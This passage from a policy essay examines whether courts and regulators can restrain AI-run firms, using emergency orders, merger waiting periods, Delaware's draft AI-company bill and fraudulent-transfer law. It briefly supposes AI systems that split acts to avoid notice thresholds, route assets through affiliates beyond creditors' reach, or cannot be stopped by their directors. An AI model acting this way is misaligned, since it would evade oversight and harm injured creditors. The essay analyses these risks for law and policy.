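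The DMV normally has to give 30 days' written notice before it restricts a permit. It could skip the notice here because it found an imminent hazard, and a hearing request from Waymo would not have suspended the restriction. The public learned of the order on November 17, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. By then Waymo had also stopped driverless freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

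Six days understates the delay, because the DMV said that similar incidents had happened on May 18, 177 days before the order. Waymo paused freeway rides that month, filed a federal recall report in June describing more than a dozen entries into closed work zones, and resumed service later in the year. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV acted because the problem had continued despite corrective actions.

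The same rules also give emergency officials a much faster power. If an official sends Waymo a message marking out an area, the company must tell its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. Nobody could reroute several hundred human taxi drivers that quickly. A firm run by software can follow orders as quickly as it does anything else, provided someone has arranged in advance how it will receive them. The DMV approved these rules only in April 2026, according to Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), so there has been little time to see how well they work.

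### The Binance theft

The largest cryptocurrency theft on record is a good measure of how fast anyone can freeze money. On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. Part of this was in *stablecoins*, digital tokens each meant to be worth a dollar. Tether and Circle, which issue the two main stablecoins, can block any wallet that holds their tokens, much as a bank can freeze an account.

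The times in the table are in New York time and come from Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) and Chowdhary's *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (2026).

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4:05 p.m. | The main theft begins and lasts about 20 minutes | Novaknown |
| 4:38 p.m. | An outside security researcher alerts Tether | Chowdhary |
| Before 5:08 p.m. | Tether and Circle begin freezing tokens | Chowdhary |
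| 5:15 p.m. | Binance says publicly that it is investigating a possible security issue | Chowdhary |
| 5:18 p.m. | Circle announces that it has frozen more than $800 million | Chowdhary |
| About 5:25 p.m. | Tether announces that it has frozen more than $1.5 billion | Chowdhary |

The two companies froze about 36% of the stolen money within 80 minutes of the start. By November 3, Binance put the total frozen or intercepted at $2.85 billion, or 45%, so five more days of work added only about $550 million. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) estimated that the thieves still held about $2.4 billion. Novaknown reports that this part was in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer that could freeze them.

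No judge or regulator appears in this timeline. The first alarm came from a volunteer group's researcher, and two private companies chose to act on it. The authorities have been slower to ask for help in a similar case. In February 2025, five days after thieves took $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) asked private companies to help. By then the thieves had spread some of the money over thousands of addresses. (The FBI was also announcing who was responsible, which takes longer to establish than the fact of a theft.)

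A freeze also works only where someone is willing to carry it out. After thieves took $292 million from the KelpDAO service in April 2026, $75 million of that was frozen on one network, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026). The thieves moved the rest through another service, whose operators would not block anyone.

### What remains slow

In most of these cases, the slow part came before anyone asked for an order.

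| Order | What prompted it | Time from prompt to order | Time from first warning to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford asset freeze, 2009 | The SEC's lawsuit | About a day | About 12 years |
| US grounding of the 737 MAX, 2019 | Second crash | 3 days | 135 days |
| Closure of Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Run on the bank | About a day | About 16 months |
| Waymo freeway ban, 2026 | Cars in a construction zone | 6 days | 177 days |

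SEC examiners had suspected since 1997 that Stanford was running a Ponzi scheme. In November 2021, bank supervisors formally criticized how Silicon Valley Bank managed its cash, and 31 of their criticisms were still open when it failed. The first 737 MAX crash killed 189 people in October 2018. The last column makes officials look worse than they were, because most early warnings come to nothing and a regulator that closed every bank with open criticisms would close many sound ones. Still, officials in all four cases had the power to act earlier, and they used it within days of a dramatic event.

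Premise 3 is therefore wrong about how fast officials can decide, but closer to right about how fast they notice problems and gather evidence. AI-run firms could make both of those steps harder. A bank's regulator will notice a run within hours, but when the furniture retailer transfers its brand to a new company by private contract, its customers may not find out for months. They would then have to prove which company owned what on which day. If the retailer had restructured itself 20 times since the transfer, this would take a long time even with accurate records.

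An applicant also has to name a respondent, although English judges have granted freezing orders against "persons unknown" since 2017. These orders help when a fraud victim can identify a bank account but not its owner, and they would also help against an AI-run group that forms new companies faster than a lawyer can list them.

### Who can carry out an order against an AI-run firm

Delaware requires each company to have a registered agent, who accepts legal papers on its behalf. The registered agent can forward an order to the directors but cannot stop the firm's AI systems, and directors who have signed whatever the systems proposed may not know how to stop them either. Courts punish disobedience with fines and, in serious cases, jail. The threat of jail may persuade a director to learn how to shut the systems down, but it has no effect on an AI system that never receives the order.

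A court can often act against a firm by giving orders to others. A federal injunction binds the defendant's employees and agents, and anyone who knows of the order and actively helps to break it. In 2010, when Microsoft wanted to shut down a network of hijacked computers whose operators it could not name, a federal judge in Virginia ordered the company that runs the .com registry to disable 277 web addresses. The operators lost the addresses before they knew about the lawsuit.

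Banks are the easiest intermediaries for courts to order, since they already freeze accounts routinely, but they make mistakes. In 2001 British tax officials served Barclays with freezing orders against two customers, and the bank carelessly let more than £2 million leave their accounts shortly afterwards. The House of Lords ruled in 2006 that Barclays did not have to compensate the officials. A bank can be in contempt of court if it knowingly helps a customer break an order, but it risks little if it is only slow or careless.

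Cloud providers could shut off the computers that run a firm's AI systems, and the developer of an AI model could block the firm's access to it. American courts can require an outside company to help enforce an order if the burden is reasonable, but the company may resist. When a judge ordered Apple in February 2016 to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's phone, Apple fought the order for weeks, until the FBI got into the phone another way. A firm that runs a freely available model on machines in three countries could also keep operating after one provider cut it off, much as the KelpDAO thieves moved to another service.

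Company registries have less to offer, because refusing to register a new company does not stop a transfer to one that already exists.

The best third party to order depends on which act the court wants to prevent. A bank can freeze the firm's cash without affecting its other work, while a cloud provider that switches off the whole firm may also stop its payroll and customer service. A judge would need to know which machines do what, and in an AI-run firm perhaps only the AI systems would have that information.

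### The cost of mistakes

Courts sometimes make mistakes when they issue orders quickly after hearing only one side. In June 2014 Microsoft persuaded a federal judge in Nevada to give it control of web addresses belonging to the company No-IP, because criminals were using some of them. No-IP learned of the order when it took effect. Microsoft failed to keep the legitimate traffic flowing, and by No-IP's count millions of addresses stopped working. Microsoft handed control back within days. No-IP said it would have shut down the criminals' addresses itself if anyone had asked.

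The Binance freeze may have had similar victims. Not all of the wallets that Tether and Circle targeted belonged to the thieves, according to Daodu's *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (2026). English claimants usually promise the court that they will pay for the damage if they freeze the wrong account, and American claimants normally have to post a bond. If an issuer wrongly blocks a wallet without going to court, the owner has no such promise or bond to rely on.

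An order can also do harm even when its facts are right. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, but that figure covers all kinds of road, so it doesn't establish the difference on freeways. If the reduction is as large on freeways, and people who would have ridden with Waymo now ride with human drivers, the ban could cause some injuries while preventing others.

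Firms can also use emergency orders against the government. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on the military use of its Claude models. Judge Rita Lin in California found that the label was probably unlawful and blocked the Pentagon from enforcing it while the lawsuit continued, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Wins Court Battle Against Pentagon*. In August the court reached the same conclusion and ruled for Anthropic, calling the label "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

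But the Pentagon had also issued a designation under a different law, which Anthropic had to challenge in another court. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation, with one judge dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for it, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The two courts were applying different statutes, so their rulings could both be right, but Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that the California judge saw no credible threat at all. If judges disagree this much after months of argument, an official who has to decide in an afternoon will sometimes be wrong.

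Judge Richard Posner put the trade-off into a formula in 1986. Let *P* be the chance that the plaintiff will win the case, *H*<sub>p</sub> the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and *H*<sub>d</sub> the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The judge should grant the order if

*P* × *H*<sub>p</sub> > (1 − *P*) × *H*<sub>d</sub>

Suppose the bunk-bed customers have a 40% chance of winning and would lose $10 million if the retailer's assets disappeared. If a freeze until trial would cost the retailer $8 million, granting it has an expected cost of $4.8 million and refusing it has an expected cost of $4 million, so the judge should refuse. A two-week freeze that cost the retailer $300,000 would have an expected cost of $180,000, so it would be worth granting if the assets could disappear within those two weeks. Judges rarely have numbers like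 these, but the formula helps explain why the orders that need the least proof also expire soonest.

Officials may be tempted to extend a short order by renewing it repeatedly. The SEC suspended trading in Canadian Javelin for more than a year by issuing consecutive ten-day orders. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not keep renewing a suspension on the same facts.

Refusing an order does more harm when the defendant can act quickly. If the retailer needed six months to move its assets, the judge could wait for better evidence. If it can move them in an afternoon, the judge should freeze them under the formula even when the customers are unlikely to win, so a larger share of the firms whose assets are frozen will have done nothing wrong.

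## Waiting periods and advance approval

A legislature could spare judges some of these rushed decisions by making firms wait. If the furniture retailer had to announce the transfer of its brand 30 days ahead, the customers hurt by its bunk beds would have time to find out, hire a lawyer and get to court.

### Waits, approvals and notices

Under a *fixed wait*, a firm announces what it plans to do and may go ahead after a set time unless an official objects. Under an *approval rule*, it may not go ahead until an official agrees, however long that takes. A *notice duty* only requires the firm to report what it is doing, sometimes after it has done it. An American public company, for instance, has four business days after completing a large acquisition to tell investors about it.

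The difference between a fixed wait and an approval rule matters most when officials are slow. The drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. The law then allowed it to start selling the drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept sending the application back as incomplete until doctors abroad linked the drug to birth defects in late 1961. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children in other countries. A less stubborn reviewer could have let it onto the American market by doing nothing. In 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve each new drug before anyone could sell it. The agency now aims to decide on most new drugs within about a year, but if it misses that target, the drug stays off the market.

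American employers with at least 100 workers must usually give 60 days' notice before they close a site or dismiss many people at once. No official reviews the plan, and an employer that skips the notice mainly owes each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits. A firm with enough cash can therefore dismiss everyone immediately and pay instead of waiting. European Union law comes closer to imposing a fixed wait, because mass dismissals normally cannot take effect until 30 days after the employer has notified a public authority.

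### American merger review, step by step

The best-known fixed waiting period in business law applies to large mergers. The steps below follow the FTC's description, and this year's thresholds come from two law firms.

1. *Threshold.* A deal may need a filing if the buyer will end up with more than $133.9 million of the other company's shares or assets, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Up to $535.5 million, the companies must generally also be large enough themselves. One of them needs sales or assets of at least $267.8 million, as Hughes Hubbard (2026) explains.
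2. *Filing.* Buyer and seller send forms about their businesses to the FTC and the Justice Department, which agree on which of them will review the deal.
3. *First wait.* The companies may not close the deal for 30 days, or 15 if it is a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy sale. The agency can end the wait early.
4. *Second request.* If the agency wants more information, the wait continues until both companies have "substantially complied" and usually for another 30 days after that.
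5. *Outcome.* The agency lets the deal through, negotiates changes or asks a federal court for a preliminary injunction. If no court order stops them, the companies can close once the wait is over.

The agency cannot forbid a merger by itself, so the wait mostly gives it time to prepare to ask a court for an emergency order. A second request would give the agency less extra time to investigate an AI-run firm than an ordinary company, which often needs months to collect the documents. A firm whose AI systems had every record on file could comply within a day, perhaps with ten million pages, and leave the agency 30 days to read them.

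The penalty for closing early is at most $53,088 a day. Over 30 days that comes to about $1.6 million, or 0.16% of a $1 billion deal. A company that expected to gain more than that by closing early would need another reason to wait, such as the risk that a court would later break up the merged company.

### What happened when Congress exempted smaller mergers

In February 2001 Congress raised the main threshold for merger filings from $15 million to $50 million. Companies making deals between those two figures no longer had to file and wait, but a merger that harmed competition was still illegal at any size, and the agencies could still sue to stop it. The economist Thomas Wollmann used this change in *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) to test whether the filing and waiting requirements had mattered.

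Filings fell from 4,926 in fiscal 2000 to 1,187 in fiscal 2002, partly because share prices collapsed and mergers of all sizes became rarer. Wollmann therefore compared the newly exempt mergers with larger ones that still had to file, before and after the change. He also separated mergers between competitors from mergers between companies in different industries, since the agencies seldom object to the second group.

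Investigations of newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, while the agencies went on investigating larger ones. Mergers between competitors then rose sharply among newly exempt deals relative to larger ones. The most natural explanation is that companies had been avoiding deals they expected the agencies to question, and stopped once they no longer had to report them.

This is good evidence that advance control changes what companies do, but it does not show how much of the effect came from waiting. The exemption removed both the notice and the wait, and a notice duty alone might have prevented many of the deals. Wollmann also counted mergers rather than measuring prices, so some of the extra deals may have been harmless. And if the FTC is right that Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp were harmful, it let two harmful deals through when it reviewed them.

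Evidence from handgun sales suggests that a waiting period can work without a reviewer. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) found that waiting periods for buying handguns cut gun homicides in American states by about 17%. This is probably because angry people calm down. An AI system with a profitable plan would presumably still pursue it 30 days later, so a waiting period for AI-run firms would have to give someone else time to act.

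### The cost to harmless firms

Companies that have done nothing wrong do most of the waiting. The agencies allow the "vast majority" of deals to proceed after the first review, according to an archived FTC page, *Merger Review*. In recent years they have sent second requests in only about 2% of cases.

Let *h* be the share of announced acts that are harmful and that a review would stop, *D* the damage each of those would have done, and *C* the average cost of waiting. Since everyone has to wait, the rule is worth having if

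*h* × *D* > *C*

Long waits make sense only for acts that are rare and large. If review stops 2% of mergers and each of those would have cost consumers $20 million, the waiting period prevents $400,000 of damage per filing, which is probably more than a month's delay costs in a typical deal. If the law imposed the same wait on every contract an AI-run firm signs, and one contract in 10,000 would do $1 million of damage, the wait would prevent only $100 of damage per contract, and very few businesses could bear a month's delay on each one.

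AI would make merger paperwork easier, but it might make the waiting period more of a burden. In 2024 the FTC adopted a longer merger form that, by its own estimate, cost companies three times as much as the old one. A federal court in Texas struck it down in February 2026, partly because the agency had not shown that the benefits reasonably outweighed the extra cost, as Mondaq reports. The old form came back into use in March, according to Dechert's *Fifth Circuit Denies FTC Stay; Pre-2025 HSR Rules Reinstated* (2026). An AI-run firm could fill in either form in minutes, so the objection to the extra cost would be much weaker. But a 30-day wait might hold back such a firm more than a slower one, because it could have done more in that time.

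American states once imposed a waiting period on transfers much like the retailer's. Under *bulk sales* laws, anyone buying most of a merchant's stock had to notify the merchant's creditors in advance, often by at least ten days, so that the merchant could not sell everything and disappear with the money. In 1989 the lawyers who draft model state laws recommended repeal because they believed such frauds had become rarer and the notices burdened honest sales. Nearly every state followed the recommendation, though California still requires 12 business days' notice. If AI makes it easy to transfer all of a company's assets in an afternoon, the case for these laws is stronger than it was in 1989, but they would have to cover brands, software and data as well as stock.

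### Waits that computers enforce

The stock exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, mainly by sending them through 38 miles of coiled cable. The SEC approved this *speed bump* in 2016. Without it, when a share's price changes elsewhere, the fastest traders could reach IEX in time to trade against orders still at the old price. The delay is far too short for a person to act, but it works because the exchange's own computers can update those orders in that time.

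Some organizations keep their money and rules in code on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and their members vote on changes. A *time lock* in the code delays a decision for a set period after the vote or the proposal. On July 28, 2024, members of the lending service Compound narrowly voted to send about $24 million to an investment vehicle that a small group of large holders had proposed. The time lock held the money for two days. Other members protested, and on July 30 the group agreed to cancel the transfer.

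On April 16, 2022, someone submitted a harmful proposal to the lending project Beanstalk. The code imposed a one-day wait, but nobody stopped the proposal in that time. It took effect on April 17, and Beanstalk lost about $182 million. The proposal was public throughout, so a longer wait would have helped only if somebody had read it.

### Delaware's draft law on AI companies

A *regulatory sandbox* is a programme in which firms test something new under supervision while officials temporarily ease some of the rules. Delaware News describes the state's AI sandbox similarly. Britain's FCA opened an influential sandbox for financial firms in 2016. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering it. This is evidence that investors liked the sandbox, but it doesn't show that the sandbox made firms safer.

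In 2025, Delaware's AI Commission approved work on a sandbox for AI agents, starting with corporate governance, according to Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*. The resulting draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (June 2, 2026), would create the *artificial intelligence company*, or AIC, which an AI agent would manage "without routine human supervision". Each AIC would have a single owner, either a person or a Delaware company, and could do any lawful business except banking.

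| Subject | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Approval | A committee decides within 30 days of the application. It can extend this once by up to 30 days, or by up to 60 if the applicant agrees |
| Test | At most 24 months from registration |
| Capital | Assets must exceed debts by more than a minimum amount, and the company must hold at least that amount in cash or similar assets |
| Switching off | The applicant swears that it is able to terminate the agent |
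| Records | The agent documents every action, and the owner keeps the records for two years after the test |
| Suspension | The Secretary of State can suspend the test at once and order the company dissolved, on reasonable grounds to believe that the owner has broken the law or is about to |
| Review | The owner can appeal from the Secretary of State to the committee, but not from the committee to a court under the state's administrative law |

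This is an approval rule, since an AIC cannot start until the committee agrees. The applicant must describe the risks, list the laws it wants to be exempt from and explain how it would wind the test down. Any agency can veto an exemption from the rules it administers.

The committee has ten voting members, including the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court. The Secretary of State chairs it and appoints two of the other members, so an owner appealing a suspension would face a committee led by the official who ordered it. Limited review leaves few ways to correct a mistaken suspension. It also makes a suspension hard to delay, unlike the order against Napster, which an appeals court paused within two days.

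The draft does not limit how fast an AIC can act after admission. An AIC could sign 1,000 contracts a day or sell its brand in an afternoon, if this fitted its stated purpose. If the furniture retailer were an AIC, its customers would rely mainly on the capital rules for protection. The owner must top up the company whenever its capital falls too low, and creditors can enforce that duty. This would protect customers better than the rules for ordinary Delaware companies, which need no minimum capital. But the customers would still have to discover the shortfall and sue, and the draft leaves the minimum amount for the Secretary of State to set.

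The draft also requires the company to tell its registered agent how to give notice to the AI system itself, as well as to a human representative. An emergency court order could then at least reach the system that has to obey it.

The bill had not been introduced in the legislature by November 19 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). A state representative told Spotlight Delaware that legislators would not consider it until 2027.

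John Nay, who runs the compliance-software company Norm Ai, and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, make the case for the bill in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). They argue that AI agents will do business whatever the law says. In their view, a legal identity would give injured people someone to sue and officials a record to inspect, while a ban would push the agents offshore. The state would benefit too. Spotlight Delaware reports that companies' taxes and fees already supply about a third of the state's revenue, and that Patibanda-Sanchez called a new type of company "a huge benefit".

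Most critics object to the limits on the owner's liability. If the AIC had enough capital when it did harm, the owner would not have to pay, unless the owner used it for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking, or should have known that it was acting outside its stated purpose. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents in October and warned that Congress might restrict such state programmes. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) also cites the law professor Andrew Baker, who found the protection too generous and poorly justified. Jenkins (2026), in *Delaware Contemplates an "Artificial Intelligence Company"*, asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of a dangerous AI, and notes that another law professor, Ann Lipton, doubts the protection would work.

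Besides limiting owners' liability, the draft removes some claims under the law of agency, which can make a person pay for what their agent does. An owner who ran the same AI system directly might not be protected from those claims. Removing them is a better objection to the draft than limited liability alone, which is a weak one because owners of ordinary companies already have it.

Critics also have reasons to distrust the supervision. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the official who would run the programme argued for it together with the head of a firm helping to design it. Quinn reports that the state's freedom of information law would not cover many of the records companies submit. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a test with no reported problems had gone well. Even the plan's supporters do not know which exemptions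 companies would request. Patrick Callahan, who chaired the group that studied the sandbox, told Spotlight Delaware that the state would find out when companies apply.

### Waits for AI developers

Some AI companies now favour waiting periods for themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law under which developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei would combine the wait with outside testing and a government power to block risky training, so that testers and officials could act during that time.

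As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model in research on making models more capable. The company doesn't need approval from an outside official to use the model after that, and it could presumably drop the rule if a competitor pulled ahead.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One likely reason is that smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Delaying one step does little to slow a project if its people and AI systems can keep working on the others. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to improve security, which was one of its stated aims.

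### Splitting, relabelling and moving abroad

A firm can also avoid a wait by arranging its acts so that none of them triggers it, most simply by splitting a large act into small ones. A buyer can acquire ten small rivals without filing for any of them, though it can't avoid a filing by buying one rival in ten parts, because merger law adds together purchases from the same company. *How to Get Away with Merger* (Wollmann, 2020) studies this in dialysis, where large chains bought many local clinics. When a purchase would have left an area with little competition, the FTC usually stopped it if the chain had to report it, and hardly ever did if the chain did not. Patients fared worse where the unreported purchases went through.

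The American rule on mass dismissals adds up job losses over 90 days. A firm with 5,000 workers at one site could still dismiss 499 of them every 91 days, nearly 2,000 in a year, without giving notice, as long as it kept every department open. A human manager might find this too much trouble, but an AI system could keep track of the limits at hundreds of sites. To prevent splitting, Delaware's draft requires an applicant to get separate approval for each new use of an AI agent and bars one AIC from owning another.

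A firm can also get the same result through a different kind of transaction. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. It did not file the deal as a merger in the United States. Britain's competition authority decided that September that the deal did count as a merger, though a harmless one. The retailer would not need to restructure its brand transfer, because American merger rules exempt deals between companies with the same owner. The rules are meant to protect competition, and such a transfer does not reduce it.

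Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's warning about AI agents moving offshore is convincing when a waiting period applies only to companies registered in a particular place, since an AI-run firm could register elsewhere the same day. It is less convincing when the rule covers any company selling to customers there. For example, a drug company can move its laboratory to any country but still needs FDA approval to sell to Americans.

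The retailer's brand is similar, because it is worth most where people already know the furniture. A law could provide that the sale of an American trademark takes effect only 30 days after the trademark office publishes notice of it, wherever the buyer is registered. The injured customers, or software working for them, could watch for these notices and ask a court to stop the sale. It would be harder to delay the transfer of customer data, because the new company needs only a copy.

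## Undoing what a company has already done

Even if the furniture retailer has moved its brand before anyone could stop it, the customers injured by its bunk beds can ask a court to reverse the move. Premise 4 of the argument from speed claims, in part, that nobody can undo what an AI-run organization has done by the time the law responds. Whether that is true depends more on what the organization did than on how quickly it acted.

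*Unwinding* means reversing a completed transaction or restructuring, or recovering what a company transferred. The table lists acts from easiest to hardest to unwind.

| Act | What the law can restore | What it can only pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger entry, such as a mistaken payment | The old balance, if the money is still there | Losses while the money was missing |
| Transfer to an affiliate, a company with the same owner | The asset or its value | Losses caused by the delay |
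| Merger | Two separate companies, though seldom the same two | Higher prices that customers paid in the meantime |
| Disclosed secret | Some control, while few people know it | The lost advantage |
| Injury | Nothing | Medical bills, lost income and pain |

An AI system could publish a competitor's secret recipe in a second, and no court could make people forget it. A retailer's restructuring takes many more steps, but a court could reverse most of them. While only a few people know a secret, officials can still limit its use. The FTC imposed a similar limit in 2021, when it made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures.

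### Fraudulent transfers

Creditors have had a remedy against hidden assets since at least 1571, when the English Parliament passed a law against transfers meant to cheat them. Nearly every American state now has a version of the same model law on *fraudulent transfers*, and federal bankruptcy law has similar rules.

A creditor can challenge a transfer by proving that the debtor made it with *actual intent* to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. Debtors rarely admit this, so judges look for warning signs, such as secrecy, a buyer with the same owner as the debtor, or a lawsuit that had just begun.

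A creditor can also win without proving a bad motive if the debtor received much less than the asset was worth and was already insolvent (owing more than it owned) or became so as a result. This rule mostly helps people who already had a claim on the day of the transfer. A child who falls out of a bunk bed a year later would usually have to prove intent, or show that the transfer left the company with too little to run its business. A firm that moves its assets before it hurts anyone is therefore much less likely to have the transfer undone than one that waits for the first lawsuit.

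State law usually gives creditors four years from a transfer to sue to undo it. If the debtor intended to hinder, delay or defraud them, they often also have a year from when they could have discovered the transfer, even if the four years have passed. The federal bankruptcy rule covers transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing, but whoever collects the bankrupt company's assets can usually rely on the longer state period too.

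The law also protects *good-faith buyers*. Someone who paid a fair price and had no reason to suspect fraud can keep what they bought. Without this protection, it would be risky to buy anything from a company that might later fail.

### Five transfers in a day

Suppose the retailer's brand, software and customer data are worth $30 million, its other assets are worth $8 million, and it owes its injured customers $20 million. One morning its AI systems sell the brand, software and data to an affiliate, Company A, for $1 million. Company A sells them to Company B for the same price, and by evening they have passed through C and D to Company E.

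Two years later, a customer wins $2 million from the retailer and finds that it cannot pay. To recover the money, she would argue as follows:

1. The retailer gave up $30 million of assets for $1 million, which is far too little.
2. That left it with $9 million against debts of $20 million, so the sale made it insolvent.
3. She was already injured when the sale took place, and she is suing within four years.
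4. The five affiliates had the same owner and paid almost nothing, so none was a good-faith buyer.

If she is right, a court can let her collect from the brand itself or order Company A to pay her $2 million. It can also order Company E to pay, since E ended up with the assets. The four later sales do not give the owner a new defence, but they could make the case slower and more expensive, especially if some of the affiliates are abroad.

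The result changes if Company E sold the brand to an unrelated furniture chain for $25 million six months after that Tuesday. The chain paid a fair price and knew nothing of the bunk beds, so it keeps the brand. The customer can still pursue the $25 million, including any part that E passed on to the owner, but the owner may have spent it or moved it where she can't collect it.

A single sale to an honest outsider therefore makes the transfers harder to undo than a hundred sales between affiliates would. Speed helps the retailer mainly by letting it find an outside buyer before a customer can get the assets frozen.

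### Johnson & Johnson's talc subsidiary

By October 2021, Johnson & Johnson (J&J) faced more than 38,000 lawsuits claiming that its talc baby powder had caused ovarian cancer. The plaintiffs said the powder contained asbestos, which J&J denies. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Third Circuit Reverses and Dismisses J&J's 'Baby Powder' Chapter 11 Case* (2023) reproduces a federal appeals court's account of what J&J did next.

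On October 12, the J&J subsidiary that had sold the powder merged into a new Texas company. Texas law lets one company divide into several. The new company split in two and ceased to exist. One of the two resulting companies took nearly all the talc claims and became LTL Management. The other took almost all the productive business, including Tylenol and Band-Aid, and merged into LTL's parent, which adopted the old subsidiary's name. Two days later LTL filed for bankruptcy, which halts lawsuits against the bankrupt company. LTL also asked the court to halt talc suits against J&J and hundreds of others.

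These steps took days, but J&J's treasurer had described such a plan in an email that July. J&J had also prepared for the objection that the split was a fraudulent transfer. LTL received only $6 million in cash and a royalty business that it valued at $367 million, but J&J and the consumer company promised to pay up to $61.5 billion towards the talc claims. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) explains that companies often add such a promise to reduce the risk that creditors will get a split undone.

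The bankruptcy failed because of the promise. In January 2023 the appeals court ruled that a company must be in financial distress to use this kind of bankruptcy, and that LTL could easily pay its debts. The court added in a footnote that if LTL gave up the promise to look poorer, creditors might challenge that as a fraudulent transfer.

J&J replaced the promise anyway. LTL filed for bankruptcy again on April 4, two hours after the judge dismissed the first case, according to ABI's *J&J’s ‘Baby Powder’ Chapter 11 Case Dismissed a Second Time*. Levitin, in *LTL, Part Deux (now with even more fraudulent transfers!)*, puts the gap at one hour and 39 minutes. He argues that LTL had swapped about $62 billion of funding for $8.9 billion, and that both this swap and the consumer company's transfer of most of its assets to J&J that January looked like fraudulent transfers.

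The judge dismissed the new case in July 2023, finding that the companies behind the new promise could cover even the worst-case estimate of the talc claims. J&J tried again in Houston in September 2024 through Red River Talc, another company created by a Texas split. ABI points out that the appeals court's requirement of financial distress did not bind the judge there. That case failed in March 2025. ABI reports that at least half of the more than 90,000 votes on J&J's $9 billion plan could not count, and that the plan would have improperly protected hundreds of other companies from lawsuits.

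None of these rulings undid the 2021 split. Cancer patients challenged it directly in May 2024. Their complaint, filed by the law firm Bailey Glasser (2024), called the split the first of three connected fraudulent transfers. That June they asked a judge to stop J&J from filing the next bankruptcy outside New Jersey. He refused because any harm was still "strictly hypothetical", according to Insurance Journal (2024). The suit paused during the Houston bankruptcy and resumed in April 2025 (Mealey's, *J&J Fraudulent Transfer Case Back On After Bankruptcy Dismissal*, 2025).

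J&J then argued that the plaintiffs could not claim their money was out of reach, because they had defeated the bankruptcies by arguing that there was enough money to pay them (Mealey's, *J&J Entities Say No Injury In Talc Asset Transfer Case* (2025)). In January 2026 the judge dismissed the suit because the patients had not shown an injury that entitled them to sue (Berg, *J&J, Talc Unit Get Patients' Bankruptcy Fraud Claims Tossed* (2026)). The court therefore did not decide whether the split was a fraudulent transfer.

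In July 2026, J&J agreed to pay $5.5 billion to settle the ovarian cancer claims. By then it had faced about 76,000 suits, according to Claims Journal's *J&J to Pay $5.5 Billion to Settle Talc-Related Cancer Claims* (2026). The deal requires at least 95% of the remaining claimants to take part. It is smaller than the plan that failed in Houston, although that plan would have spread its payments over 25 years. The plaintiffs' position had weakened a week earlier, when a federal judge ordered them to show why their claims should survive given that their witnesses could not directly link the powder to their cancers, according to ABC News' *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement* (2026).

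J&J, a company run by people, carried out a split in one day and then spent almost five years defending it in one form or another. That supports premise 3, that legal institutions are too slow, better than it supports premise 4. The courts denied J&J the bankruptcy protection it wanted from the split, and the money to pay claims was still there. But the claimants lost time, which people with cancer cannot get back. The first bankruptcy alone held up their lawsuits for most of 18 months.

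A court can also make a company pay an old debt without reversing its restructuring. Mondaq reports that Plastronics tried to escape royalty payments through a split like J&J's, and that a federal appeals court upheld damages for the unpaid royalties.

### Taking back pay

Some of the money from misconduct goes to executives as bonuses. Since December 2023, companies listed on American exchanges have needed a *clawback* policy. If a company corrects a significant error in its accounts, it must recover any bonus its executives earned in the previous three years because of the wrong figures, even if they were not to blame. Congress ordered this rule in 2010, so it took 13 years to reach companies.

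Clawbacks would recover little from an AI-run firm that pays no executive bonuses. Its profits would go mostly to its owner. A creditor can sometimes recover those payments as fraudulent transfers, because a company gets nothing in return for a dividend.

### Separating companies that have merged

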